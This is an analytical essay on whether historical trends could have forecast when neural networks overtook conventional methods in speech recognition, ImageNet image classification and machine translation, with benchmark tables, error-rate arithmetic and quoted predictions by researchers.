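Speech recognition has the best records, so it is the best field for testing the usual explanations for the delay. Too little computing power clearly caused part of the delay. The largest network in the 1998 system had 8,000 intermediate units and took 21 days to train on special-purpose hardware. The memory of another custom machine limited the recurrent networks to about 80,000 parameters.

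Faster machines would not have been enough without more recorded speech. *Size matters* (Ellis and Morgan, 1999) found that, for a fixed training time, networks did best with about 25 slices of speech per parameter. The 142 hours of speech available in 1998 came to 32 million slices, enough for about 1.3 million parameters at that ratio, but the largest network already had 2.5 million. However, the conventional groups did better with the same recordings, so a shortage of data can't explain the gap by itself.

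Missing training techniques look less important than people first thought. When networks won, many researchers credited a new preliminary stage of training on unlabelled data. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014) points out that networks without that stage did just as well on several benchmarks, and that the new systems were much like the old ones, but with more computing power, more data and better optimisation. However, a forecaster who followed the leading neural design of the 1990s would have picked the wrong type of network. The recurrent network was the best single component of the 1998 system, but Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) called the results of recurrent networks in speech "disappointing" and said they were behind those of deep networks without feedback.

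Conventional systems were also improving by adapting to each speaker's voice. In the 1993 tests, adaptation cut one company's errors by 20 to 30%, and another's error rate for non-native speakers fell from 32.0% to 14.5%. The hybrids could not easily copy this, because the standard method adjusted the bell curves, which they had removed. Robinson and his colleagues blame the lack of adaptation for much of their deficit, and the figures are roughly consistent with that. Cutting their 20.8% error rate by 20 to 30% gives about 15 to 17%, which is much closer to IBM's 13.5% but still behind.

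### What an observer in 1995 could have measured

An observer hardly needed a trend line for the games, because by 1995 researchers had tried TD-Gammon's method on chess and Go and found that backgammon was a special case.

For speech, the most useful measurement would have been how fast the error fell as the network and its training data grew. *Broadcast News*, a set of slides by Ellis (1998), contains such a series. The last column gives the error rate when the network was combined with the same recurrent network each time.

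| Intermediate units | Hours of speech | Days of training | Error alone | Error combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 | 4 | 38.6% | 30.4% |
| 4,000 | 74 | 7 | 35.3% | 29.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 | 21 | 31.6% | 26.8% |

Each step doubles both the network and the data, which roughly quadruples the arithmetic and cuts the network's errors by about 9.5%. At that rate, lowering the error rate from 20.8% to IBM's 13.5% takes 4.3 steps, which requires about 400 times as much computing and 2,800 hours of speech. That training run would have taken 23 years on the 1998 hardware. If the computing that a fixed budget buys doubles every 18 months, each step takes three years, and the network matches IBM's error rate after 13 years, in 2011.

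That is the right year, but partly by luck. The combined error fell by only 6% a step, and using that rate moves the date to 2019. If computing doubles every two years instead, the two dates become 2015 and 2025. Some of the improvement also came from better training labels, and Ellis and Morgan saw diminishing returns in their largest systems. The most serious problem is that the forecast assumes conventional recognisers stop improving. A 9.5% cut in error every three years is only about 3% a year, so if conventional recognisers kept improving faster than that, neural networks would never catch up.

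The same figures are much more useful for judging whether a crossover would come within five years. Five years of cheaper computing would have brought the hybrid to about 17.6%, well short of what IBM had already achieved. The series dates from 1998, but in 1995 researchers could have run a smaller one on the Wall Street Journal recordings from the ARPA tests. They could probably have concluded from it that the switch was not close, but not whether it would come in 13 years, in 27 or at all.

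## Speech recognition, 2001 to 2012

Whether neural networks could catch up in speech recognition depended on how fast conventional recognisers kept improving after 1998. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) organised public tests that help to measure this improvement. One long-running series used telephone conversations, which are hard to transcribe because people hesitate, repeat themselves and correct what they have just said.

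The score was again the *word error rate*. For a transcript of $N$ words, with $S$ substitutions (wrong words), $D$ deletions (missing words) and $I$ insertions (extra words), it is

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}.$$

Cambridge University had the best result among the competitors in NIST's March 2000 test (NIST, 2000). Over about 43,000 words, its system had a word error rate of 25.4%, made up of 15.2% substitutions, 7.7% deletions and 2.5% insertions. Subtracting the full error rate from 100% gives an accuracy of 74.6%, but the system got 77.1% of the spoken words right, because insertions are extra words rather than mistakes on words that were spoken. Reported "accuracy" can therefore differ by a few percentage points depending on whether it counts insertions.

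### The telephone tests

The earliest published attempt to transcribe Switchboard, the main collection of recordings, had an error rate of around 78%, though the work was meant to identify topics and speakers. The table gives the lowest error rates in the later tests. The 1995 and 1997 figures come from ISIP, a speech laboratory at Mississippi State University. The 2002 figure is from *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003), and the last two are from *Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program* (Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, 2006).

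| Test | Lowest error rate | Recordings |
|---|---|---|
| April 1995 | 43% | Switchboard (strangers discussing a set topic) |
| Autumn 1997 | 44.9% | Switchboard-2 and CallHome (calls to family and close friends) |
| March 2000 | 25.4% | Switchboard and CallHome |
| April 2002 | 23.9% | Switchboard, Switchboard-2 and mobile calls |
| Spring 2003 | 20.4% | Switchboard and Fisher, a newer collection |
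| Autumn 2004 | 15.2% | New recordings |

Over the whole period, the lowest error rate fell by an average of about 10% a year. Between March 2000 and April 2002 it fell by only about 3% a year, so anyone looking at the results in 2002 could reasonably have thought that progress was coming to an end.

But the recordings changed almost every time, and they affect the error rate as much as the recognisers do. The apparent setback between 1995 and 1997 came from adding CallHome, on which the best system had an error rate of 53.7%, compared with 35.1% for the best on Switchboard-2. During development, one version of the Cambridge recogniser had an error rate of 19.3% on Switchboard and 35.8% on mobile calls. The 2002 test dropped CallHome and added mobile calls, so the small gain since 2000 doesn't measure how much the recognisers had improved.

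Comparing two systems on the same recordings is safer. In March 2000 NIST also scored a system that the company Dragon had built for the 1998 test. Its error rate was 30.0%, so Cambridge's system made 15% fewer errors, although Dragon's may not have been the best system of 1998. IBM's 2004 system allows a better comparison. Its error rate on the 2003 test was 16.1%, while the best 2003 entrant's was 20.4%, so errors fell by 21% in about a year and a half.

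NIST also had a "progress" test to measure year-to-year change. Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005) report in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* that their joint system's error rate fell from 17.5% in 2003 to 13.5% in 2004, while the system ran more than 20 times as fast. The old method was therefore improving quickly just after it had seemed to slow down.

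The last test on telephone speech took place in October 2004, according to NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a history of the tests. The tests of 2005, 2006, 2007 and 2009 used recordings of meetings, so their scores cannot be placed on the same trend line. There is therefore no official telephone result for the six years in which a forecaster would most have wanted to know whether the incumbent method had levelled off.

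### Predictions from the slowdown

Doubts about the old method began much earlier. Levinson's *Speech Recognition Technology* (1995) describes an argument at a colloquium on talking to machines. Most of those who spoke thought the best experimental systems made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that the systems that eventually matched people would look much like the existing ones. Levinson disagreed on both points. He thought small improvements were "highly unlikely" to produce a machine that could follow ordinary conversation, and that researchers should try to extract the meaning of speech first and derive the words from it. He expected progress to be painfully slow at first, but thought human-level recognition would be everywhere in 40 to 50 years, between 2035 and 2045.

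That forecast gives a date for the human milestone, not the crossover, and the date now looks too late. By the early 2020s, the best published error rate on the Switchboard part of the March 2000 test was below 5%, although most of the speakers in that test also appear in the training recordings. The majority came closer on how the change would begin. The neural networks that won in 2011 replaced only one component of the existing recogniser and were not designed to interpret the meaning of speech.

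The best-known account of the slowdown is *Rest in Peas*, published in May 2010. Fortner (2010) wrote that accuracy had "flat-lined in 2001" at about 80%, compared with up to 98% for people, and that adding data or computing power had made no difference. He cited researchers at Carnegie Mellon University who had checked again in 2006 and found no change. He concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had reached a dead end. In *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?* the programmer Jeff Atwood repeated the 80% figure and reported that Google's phone app had just searched for "blue boy" when he said "balloon boy".

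Fortner wrongly gave 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech, and so missed two years of rapid improvement. The error rate in 2004 was 15.2%, or about 85% accuracy. More data had also helped. When Prasad and colleagues increased their recorded speech from 370 to 2,300 hours, the error rate of one of their recognisers fell from 24.6% to 21.5%.

But those figures could also justify pessimism, because six times as much speech had removed only an eighth of the errors. At that rate, halving the error rate by adding data alone would take about 12,000 times as much speech, or nearly 30 million hours. Hain and colleagues had seen similar diminishing returns on a smaller scale. Trebling 20 hours of training speech cut their error rate by more than 4 points, but trebling it again cut it by only 1.6. Fortner had good reason to doubt that the existing method would reach human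 accuracy, but he wrongly assumed that nobody would find a better one.

Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of the speech company SpeechCycle, made roughly that objection in the industry's reply, *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, published in Speech Technology. He called the essay "poorly informed" and wrote that funding had not disappeared after 2001 but had moved to security work after the September 11 attacks. He added that a single accuracy figure means little unless the task is specified, since companies could tune recognisers for narrow uses to well above 90%. He ended by hoping that "some smart kid from a university somewhere will figure out a smarter recipe". Four months later George Dahl, a University of Toronto student who had been an intern at Microsoft, and three Microsoft researchers submitted a paper that described such a recipe. But Pieraccini had given no date,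 so his remark can't count as a prediction of the crossover.

### From speech sounds to telephone calls

Neural networks remained in use after the hybrid recognisers of the 1990s. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2012), in *Context-Dependent Pre-Trained Deep Neural Networks for Large-Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, the paper submitted in 2010, recall that around 1999 researchers began passing a network's output to a conventional recogniser as an extra description of the sound, instead of having the network estimate the probability of each state. This let them keep every refinement developed for the bell curves. Stolcke, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *Recent Innovations in Speech-to-Text Transcription at SRI-ICSI-UW*, describe a leading system that worked this way. The French half of Prasad's system used a network to help predict the next word, which took another 0.3 to 0.5 points off the error rate.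 The scores of conventional systems therefore already included some of the progress in neural networks.

Neural networks re-emerged as a competitive method in 2009, when Abdel-rahman Mohamed, Dahl and Geoffrey Hinton tried one with many layers on TIMIT, a small collection of sentences read aloud. Experts have marked every speech sound, or phone, in these sentences, and the recogniser has to name the phones rather than the words. Dahl and colleagues call the results of this and similar work "very competitive".

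Dahl's group then moved to whole phrases, using real spoken requests to Microsoft's mobile search service. Their system was still a hybrid, with a network inside a hidden Markov model, but the network had more layers than most of its predecessors. The researchers first trained these layers on unlabelled speech. The network also estimated the probabilities of the same context-dependent states that the best conventional recognisers used, whereas most earlier networks had estimated cruder categories, such as a phone regardless of its neighbours. Graphics processors had also made much larger networks practical.

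The new system made 16.0% fewer sentence errors than a conventional recogniser trained by a *discriminative* method, which adjusts the bell curves to reduce mistakes instead of just fitting the recordings. It made 23.2% fewer than a conventional recogniser without that training. A request counts as a sentence error if any word in it is wrong. The published gains imply that about 36% of requests went wrong with the stronger conventional system and about 30% with the new one. The comparison with the stronger system makes this win more convincing than many earlier ones, but the test was Microsoft's own and had no public series of scores.

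A result for telephone conversations followed in August 2011. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the error rate on the Fisher half of NIST's 2003 test from 27.4% to 18.5%, or by about a third. The comparison was fair as a test of one component against another, because both figures are for a recogniser that goes through the recordings once and does not adapt to the speaker, and the baseline had discriminative training.

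The old method could do better than this baseline, however. On the same Fisher recordings, Prasad and colleagues had already reached an error rate of 17.9% in 2004 with bell curves, 2,300 hours of training speech and adaptation to each speaker, before they added discriminative training. IBM's complete system of 2004 had an error rate of 16.1% on the whole 2003 test, including the Switchboard half, which had been much harder for Prasad's recogniser. So the deep network of 2011 clearly beat a comparable conventional recogniser, but it was still slightly less accurate than a more elaborate one from 2004.

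The crossover on telephone speech had not quite happened by August 2011 if it requires beating the best existing system on the accepted measure. The usual date rests instead on the like-for-like result. That seems reasonable, because changing one component gave an improvement of a third and the other refinements could be added later, but it makes the date uncertain by perhaps a year or two. Adoption was quick. In 2012 groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published a joint review of their results with deep networks, and that year Google began using one for voice search on Android phones.

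### A hindcast from 2008

At the end of 2008, an observer could have judged the incumbent method's progress from the telephone series, which had results up to 2004. For neural networks competing as stand-alone recognisers, the best available series was still the one from 1998, which implied that errors would fall by only about 3% a year.

Conventional recognisers had been cutting their errors by about 10% a year. The closing rate was therefore negative, and the lines never meet.

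An observer more generous to neural networks might have assumed that the old method stopped improving in 2004. In the 1998 broadcast-news test, the joint neural system made 54% more errors than IBM's. If IBM's error rate then fell by 10% a year for six years and the network's by 3%, the network would have been making about 2.4 times as many errors by 2004. At 3% a year, it would have needed another 29 years to catch up, putting the crossover in 2033. This calculation applies a rate of improvement from telephone speech to broadcast news, so the exact year means little. But no plausible adjustment moves the crossover to 2011 unless the networks begin to improve much faster, and in 2008 no published result on a large vocabulary showed that they had.

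### A hindcast from 2010

The TIMIT results were public by the end of 2010. An observer could have concluded from them that deep networks deserved attention, but had no sound way to predict from them when deep networks would overtake older methods on telephone speech.

One difficulty is that a word recogniser relies heavily on a language model, which estimates how likely each word is to follow the ones before it. *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*, a 2013 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes an experiment in which Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen varied the language model but kept the part of the recogniser that processes sound the same. The word error rate was 5.1% when the language model took account of the two preceding words, 7.4% with one preceding word, 32.8% with none, and 69.2% with no language model at all.

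The same post says typical recognisers of the time had a phone error rate of around 30%. If the errors were independent, such a recogniser would get every phone in a five-phone word right only about 17% of the time, yet with a good language model it might miss only one word in twenty. Reducing phone errors could therefore reduce word errors a lot or hardly at all, depending on whether the language model was already correcting those phone errors.

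The test conditions differed too. TIMIT consists of carefully read sentences, while callers on Switchboard mumble and interrupt themselves. The TIMIT networks estimated each phone without regard to its neighbours, whereas the best telephone systems had used context and adaptation to the speaker for years. The 1989 network for three Japanese consonants was also a reason for doubt, because its large lead had never carried over to whole sentences.

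A trend line could not have helped either, because no deep network had a published score on telephone speech. Both the gap $G$ at the time and the rate at which it was closing were therefore unknown. A careful observer would have given no date, though a bolder one could have guessed, based on a judgement about the method rather than any series of results, that the switch would come within a few years.

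### A hindcast from early 2011

The evidence changed on 5 April 2011, when the voice-search paper appeared online. The challenger was already ahead on that task. It was still uncertain whether the lead would carry over to telephone conversations, but the case for expecting it was much stronger than a few months earlier, because the new test used words instead of phones, real requests instead of careful reading, and a conventional system with discriminative training for comparison.

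An observer who assumed the same 16% reduction in errors would have expected the 27.4% baseline to fall to 23.0%, and so would have forecast a win over a comparable recogniser as soon as somebody ran the test. The win came in August and was about twice as large as this rule predicts. For the stricter crossover, the same reduction would take IBM's 16.1% down to about 13.5%. That would require the gain to survive speaker adaptation, which had been hard to replicate in the hybrids of the 1990s, and a team to build a complete system around the network. A forecast that this crossover would come within two years would have been defensible.

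The public therefore had less than five months' warning of the August result. People at Microsoft Research had about a year, because Dahl and his co-authors had submitted their manuscript on 8 September 2010. Both warnings came from a lead on one task and a judgement that the next was similar enough for the lead to carry over, not from extrapolating two trends to the point where they crossed. The length of the warning depended mainly on how long researchers took to move from the first task to the second.

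## Image classification, 2010 to 2012

Neural networks won on easier tasks with photographs before they won on the one researchers watched most closely, as they had with speech. But a forecaster had better records for photographs than for speech, because the ImageNet organisers published scores every year from 2010, while NIST stopped testing telephone speech in 2004.

### What the contest's own scores implied

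The contest's five-label rule allows for photographs that show several things but have only one correct label. Let $d_{ij}$ be 0 if the program's $j$-th label for photograph $i$ is correct and 1 if it is wrong. Over $N$ photographs, the *top-five error* is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} d_{ij}.$$

The minimum is 0 if any of the five labels is right. Choosing five of the 1,000 categories at random gives an error of 99.5%.

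The table combines the scores and the changes of category that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* records.

| Year | Best hand-designed system | Best neural network | Categories changed since the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% (NEC and two universities) | None entered | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% (Xerox) | None entered | 321 |
| 2012 | 26.2% (University of Tokyo) | 16.4% (University of Toronto) | 90 |

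The NEC system summarised small patches of each photograph with SIFT, a hand-designed method that records the directions in which brightness changes, and with a similar method for texture. Xerox used Fisher vectors, which describe how the patches in one photograph differ from typical patches. The Toronto network, later called AlexNet, learned its own features.

Extending the 2010–11 line by a year gives an error rate of 23.4% for 2012. The choice of scale hardly matters over one year, as the forecast is 23.6% on a logarithmic scale and 23.8% with reciprocals. AlexNet's error rate was about 7 points lower than these forecasts. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* equates this jump to three to six years of earlier progress. The best hand-designed system's error rate was more than 2 points higher than forecast. Luck in the choice of test photographs can't explain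 AlexNet's lead, because the organisers' 99.9% confidence intervals, 16.0% to 16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7% to 26.7% for the runner-up, don't overlap.

The 2010–11 slope rests on only two results, and a third of the categories changed between them. The contest also provided no trend for learned methods. The closest entry to a learned method was probably MIT's Hminmax in 2010, whose name suggests HMAX, a layered design like a convolutional network but with largely fixed filters. Its error rate was 54.4%, 26 points higher than the winner's, and it was not entered again in 2011. A forecaster who used it to represent learned methods could not have calculated how fast the gap was closing.

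### Networks on small pictures

In 2008 convolutional networks still looked weak at recognising objects. In slides for a workshop discussion, Yann LeCun, who had led the work on LeNet, reported that a convolutional network trained in the usual way recognised 20% of the pictures in the Caltech 101 collection (LeCun, in *Panel on Shape Representation*). Another panellist's slides showed 73% for a method that did not use a neural network. LeCun said that convolutional networks worked well with few categories and many examples of each. Caltech 101 had 101 categories, usually with only 15 to 30 training pictures in each.

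The networks improved quickly once researchers trained them on graphics processors, chips made for video games that could run this kind of program up to a hundred times as fast as an ordinary processor. Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier, Jürgen Schmidhuber and their colleagues at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA did much of this work. They published results in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* in January 2011 and *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* in February 2012. The table gives the networks' error rates.

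| Task | Date | Their network | Best rival | Rival's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2010 | 0.35% | 0.39% | Neural network |
| Toy objects (NORB) | January 2011 | 2.53% | 2.87% | Neural network |
| Traffic signs | 2011 contest | 0.56% | About six times as high | Best non-neural entry |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | February 2012 | 0.23% | 0.27% | Their own earlier networks |
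| Chinese characters | February 2012 | 6.5% | 10.01% | Designed features |
| Small colour pictures (CIFAR-10) | February 2012 | 11.21% | 18.5% | Features by Coates and Ng |

The digit and toy results are weak evidence of a coming crossover, because the previous records also belonged to neural networks. The traffic-sign contest is much better evidence, because it was public and other groups entered hand-designed systems. According to *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), an overview by Schmidhuber, people misread 1.19% of the signs, about twice as many as the winning network. The nearest neural competitor made three times as many errors as the winner. By the definition used here, the crossover on traffic signs came in 2011, a year before the one on ImageNet.

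But the organisers supplied a box around each sign, and the network received the contents at 48 by 48 pixels. CIFAR-10 was closer to ordinary photography. Its pictures, only 32 pixels square, show ten kinds of animal and vehicle at different sizes, sometimes partly out of frame. The networks had no secure lead on it in 2011. Cireşan's group claimed the record in January with an error rate of 19.51%, and Adam Coates and Andrew Ng took it later that year with 18.5%. Cireşan's group won clearly in February 2012 by averaging the answers of eight networks. Training on distorted copies of the pictures was essential to this result, as small random shifts alone had cut a network's error from 28% to 20%.

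### Could it have happened in 2011?

Training times on the Chinese characters can be used to estimate how long a similar network would have taken to train on ImageNet. The character task had 939,000 training images in 3,755 classes, compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million in 1,000, but its images were far smaller. One pass through the characters took 3.4 hours on a graphics processor. AlexNet's input was 224 pixels square, 22 times as many pixels as a character image. At the same speed per pixel, one pass through ImageNet would have taken about 100 hours, and twenty passes about 12 weeks. Four processors could have done it in three weeks if they had shared the work perfectly.

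Cireşan and colleagues called speed "still a limiting factor" in January 2011, but they already had a computer with four graphics processors, including two of the model that AlexNet later ran on. It was also practical to use a trained network on a larger picture. In *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (2012), Farabet, Couprie and colleagues used learned features to label the parts of a 320-by-240 photograph in under a second.

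Whether the network would have won is less certain. With 60 million adjustable numbers, it could easily have fitted the training photographs too closely and done badly on new ones. To prevent this, the Toronto team used *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training example, so that no unit can depend on particular others. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, tested it on the 2010 ImageNet photographs, counting only a program's first label. Dropout lowered their network's error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. A hand-designed system had reached 45.7% in 2011, so their network beat it only with dropout.

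Even so, a team in 2011 might have overtaken the hand-engineered methods without it, though probably by a narrow margin. The 48.6% comes from a single network, and averaging several would have had to remove only 6% of the errors to match the hand-engineered result. Cireşan and colleagues found that averaging removed 30 to 40% of errors on their small pictures. The 2010 contest winner was itself an average of six models.

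This estimate relies on hindsight, since it starts from a network design that proved to work. Somebody making the same calculation at the end of 2011 would have known that networks did very well on signs and characters, were slightly behind on CIFAR-10 and had done badly on Caltech 101. Those results justified an experiment on ImageNet, but not a confident forecast of its outcome.

### Three months' notice

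Hinton and colleagues posted their dropout results in July 2012, before the contest results came out in October. The July comparison was in one respect better than the contest's annual series, because every system had classified the same photographs. The 2010 winner's one-label error was 47.2%, so the hand-designed systems had reduced the error by 1.5 points in a year. At that rate, they would have reached 44.2% in 2012, and the network with dropout already had a lower error than that.

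Although that result arguably moves the crossover to July, October still seems the better date, because the researchers had scored themselves on a test whose answers were public and had not reported the contest's usual measure. The result was also easy to miss, because it takes up one paragraph of a paper about a training technique, among results for digits, speech and news articles.

The network made 7% fewer errors than the best hand-designed system. A reader who noticed this could have forecast that a network might win the next contest, but not by how much. Applying the same reduction to the 2011 contest's error rate of 25.8% gives 23.9%, almost exactly where the trend for hand-designed systems was heading, so the two approaches would have seemed about equally likely to win.

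The forecast was too cautious partly because the network was still improving. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported a one-label error of 39.7% on the same photographs. The network also had a proportionally larger lead over the 2010 winner when programs could give five labels, making 33% fewer errors (18.9% against 28.2%), compared with 16% fewer when they could give only one.

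### What researchers said

LeCun had predicted the direction of the change in 2008. "We will have to learn the features," he wrote in his slides, where he also described the leading systems as too shallow. But he conceded that feature learning "has not worked as well" for objects as for handwriting, and he gave no date. His diagnosis, that networks had failed on Caltech 101 for lack of examples, was more useful than his prediction because it implied that they should do much better on ImageNet, which had about 1,200 training photographs per category. Nobody tested that in the contests of 2010 and 2011.

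In January 2011 Cireşan and colleagues wrote that deep layered networks were "by community consensus" among the most promising designs for recognising objects. That year's contest entries suggest otherwise, or at least that researchers who held this view did not act on it. A 2011 post on the machine-learning blog that later published *Deep Learning 2012* noted four sessions on neural networks at that summer's International Conference on Machine Learning. It said neural networks seemed to be "making a comeback", but that it might be too early to call.

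The organisers' slides for the October 2012 workshop give little sense of a break with the past. In *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012) list convolutional networks as that year's promising technique, below the techniques of 2010 and 2011. On a later slide, they ask whether they should run the contest in 2013.

The audience seems to have been more shaken. *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) quotes an anonymous vision researcher who remembered leading figures protesting that the result was "not possible" and that the method would fail at other kinds of recognition. In the same account, Fei-Fei Li, one of the organisers, asks LeCun whether these models differ from the ones he invented in the 1980s, and he replies that they are exactly the same. The interview took place in March 2018, and the speaker misremembered several numbers,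 including the size of the network, so the account is better evidence of the mood than of what anyone said.

Opinion then changed quickly. On 23 November, the New York Times carried a front-page article about deep learning, according to IPAM's *LeCun Cited in NYT Article on Machine Learning* (2012). *Deep Learning 2012* called the method's progress that year "a significant capability breakout", though it listed image recognition last among the signs, after a data-science competition, speech recognition and support from industry. By July 2013, LeCun was describing designed features with a trained classifier as "the traditional model" in *Deep Learning & Convolutional Networks In Vision* (2013).

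### How fast the field switched

Only one of the six teams in 2012 used a convolutional network. The number in 2013 can be estimated roughly from the organisers' table of scores. Of the 18 teams that entered the classification task, 13 had error rates below 22%, far lower than any hand-designed system had achieved, and the other five had error rates of 24.4% or higher. If the 13 used convolutional networks and the five did not, about 72% of the teams used them in 2013. Half of the 18 beat AlexNet's 16.4%.

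By 2014, almost every team used a convolutional network, and all but one of the classification error rates were below 19%. The exception was 99.5%, the same as random guessing. Google's GoogLeNet won with an error rate of 6.7%.

New teams account for part of this, but established groups switched too. These are the top-five errors of three that had competed in 2012 with designed features:

| Group | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
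|---|---|---|---|
| University of Tokyo | 26.2% | 24.4% | 18.3% |
| University of Oxford | 27.0% | 15.2% | 7.3% |
| University of Amsterdam | 29.6% | 14.3% | 12.1% |

Newcomers could start from a design that already worked. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus started with AlexNet, examined what its layers responded to, and found variants that performed better. They also reused the trained network on other collections of pictures by retraining only its last layer, so groups with fewer pictures of their own could still benefit from ImageNet's million photographs. Zeiler's company, Clarifai, won the 2013 classification contest with an error rate of 11.7%.

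The switch to learned methods took longer in object detection, where a program has to find and outline every object of 200 kinds. When the contest added this task in 2013, the University of Amsterdam won it with hand-engineered colour features, using a convolutional network only to adjust the scores. A year later, all the leading detection teams relied heavily on convolutional networks.

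## Machine translation, 2013 to 2016, and the later move to language models

The switch in machine translation is better documented than those in speech recognition and image classification. Every year since 2006, research groups have entered a contest called WMT, in which they all translate the same set of new texts and judges compare the results. One entrant, the University of Edinburgh, ran older and newer methods side by side and scored four years of its systems on a single test, which provides close to the data required for the crossing-date formula.

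The established method was phrase-based translation. A phrase-based program split a sentence into short runs of words, looked up possible translations of each run in a table compiled from human-translated text, and searched for the combination and order with the best total score. The score added up many separate measures, such as how common each translation was and how natural the result looked in the target language. Syntax-based systems worked similarly but used grammatical patterns, which made it easier to move a whole clause.

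A neural translator does the whole job with one network, which writes the translation $T$ of a sentence $S$ one word at a time. It estimates the probability of each word $y_i$ from the source sentence and all the words it has written so far:

$$P(T \mid S) = \prod_i P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, S).$$

In 2014 Sutskever and colleagues at Google built a network that compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, much as Forcada and Ñeco had done in 1997. Networks of this kind did worse on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues addressed this the same year by keeping a separate list of numbers for every source word. Before writing each new word, their network estimates how much each source word matters and averages the lists using those estimates as weights. This step is called attention.

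*Neural Machine Translation* (Sennrich, 2016), a set of lecture slides by a member of the Edinburgh team, gives an example of how the methods differed. A German sentence reported that officials of the Fed, the US central bank, had reversed some cuts. The phrase-based system lost the part of the German verb that comes at the end, so its translation said that they "made these cuts". The neural system translated the reversal correctly but attributed it to FedEx.

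### Edinburgh's yearly results

The usual automatic score, BLEU, compares a program's translation with one made by a person. It takes the fraction of the program's words that also occur in the human version, and then the same fraction for runs of two, three and four words. If these fractions over a whole test are $p_1$ to $p_4$, the score is

$$\mathrm{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}.$$

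$B$ is a penalty for translations that are too short. It equals 1 if the program's output is at least as long as the human version. If the output has $c$ words and the human version has a larger number, $h$, it equals $e^{1 - h/c}$. Fractions of 60%, 35%, 20% and 12% give a score of 26.6, or 23.8 if the output is a tenth shorter than the human version. A good translation can score badly if it uses different words from the human version.

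Sennrich's chart gives these BLEU scores for English to German. All the systems translated the same news articles from 2013, so their scores are comparable, unlike those in the telephone-speech series, where the recordings kept changing.

| Year | Phrase-based | Syntax-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 20.3 | 19.4 | – |
| 2014 | 20.9 | 20.2 | – |
| 2015 | 20.8 | 22.0 | 18.9 |
| 2016 | 21.5 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

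The neural score for 2015 came from the University of Montreal, and all the other scores came from Edinburgh. An earlier version of the chart, in Sennrich's July 2016 talk *Neural Machine Translation: Breaking the Performance Plateau*, has no neural score for 2015.

Suppose an observer had the whole table up to 2015. The gap $G$ was 22.0 − 18.9, or 3.1 points, and the best older system had gained 0.85 points a year since 2013. With only one neural score, the observer would have had to guess how fast neural systems were improving. If they gained 1 point a year, they would draw level in 2036. At 2 points a year they would do so in 2018, and at 4 points in 2016.

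A forecaster might have used the field's long-run rate of progress. Sennrich's July talk cites a comparison in which the best English-to-German score on a fixed test rose from 14.6 in 2007 to 23.6 in 2014, or about 1.3 points a year. With that figure, the gap closes by 0.44 points a year and the crossing comes in 2022.

The neural systems' slope could be calculated only once the 2016 score was known, and by that time the neural system was 2.6 points ahead. The slope was 5.8 points a year. The best older system gained only 0.1 points that year, so the gap closed at 5.7 points a year, and the formula puts the crossing about six and a half months after the 2015 result. The slope is also unreliable, because it compares one laboratory's network with another's. A later version of the chart, in Sennrich's slides *NMT*, gives a neural score of 26.0 for 2017, a gain of 1.3 points, whereas extending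 the line from 2015 and 2016 would have predicted 30.5.

Two scores for each method would not necessarily have helped. Edinburgh's syntax-based system was 0.9 points behind its phrase-based one in 2013 and 0.7 behind in 2014. Extrapolating that gain of 0.2 points a year would have put the crossing in about 2018, but the syntax-based system was already 1.2 points ahead in 2015. When differences are this small, a single year's engineering improvements can outweigh the trend.

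### What researchers knew in 2014 and 2015

The chart makes neural translation look further behind in 2015 than it was. Early networks could produce only words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 30,000 to 80,000. *On Using Very Large Target Vocabulary for Neural Machine Translation* (Jean, Cho and colleagues, December 2014) presented a way to train with far more words by using only a sample of the vocabulary at each step. It reported that an average of several such networks roughly matched the best BLEU scores on that year's WMT texts, from English to German and from English to French.

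The Montreal group entered WMT in 2015. *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT'15* (Jean, Firat and colleagues, 2015) reports the group's results in five translation directions. The BLEU ranking in the table covers only systems trained on the data the organisers provided.

| Direction | BLEU | Rank by BLEU | Rank by human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 24.8 | 1 of 11 | 1–2 of 16 |
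| English to Czech | 18.3 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Czech to English | 23.3 | 3 of 6 | 3–4 of 7 |
| German to English | 27.6 | 6 of 9 | 6–7 of 13 |
| Finnish to English | 13.6 | 7 of 9 | 10 of 14 |

In the same year that the chart shows neural translation 3.1 points behind, a neural system had the best BLEU score in the contest itself from English to German. Averaging may explain part of the difference, since the group's single network scored 22.4 in that direction and its average of several networks scored 24.8. If the chart's 18.9 belongs to a single network, averaging might have raised it to about 21.3, still below the syntax-based system's 22.0. The rest probably comes from the choice of test articles or from changes to the network, but either way the size and even the direction of the gap depended on which test a forecaster used.

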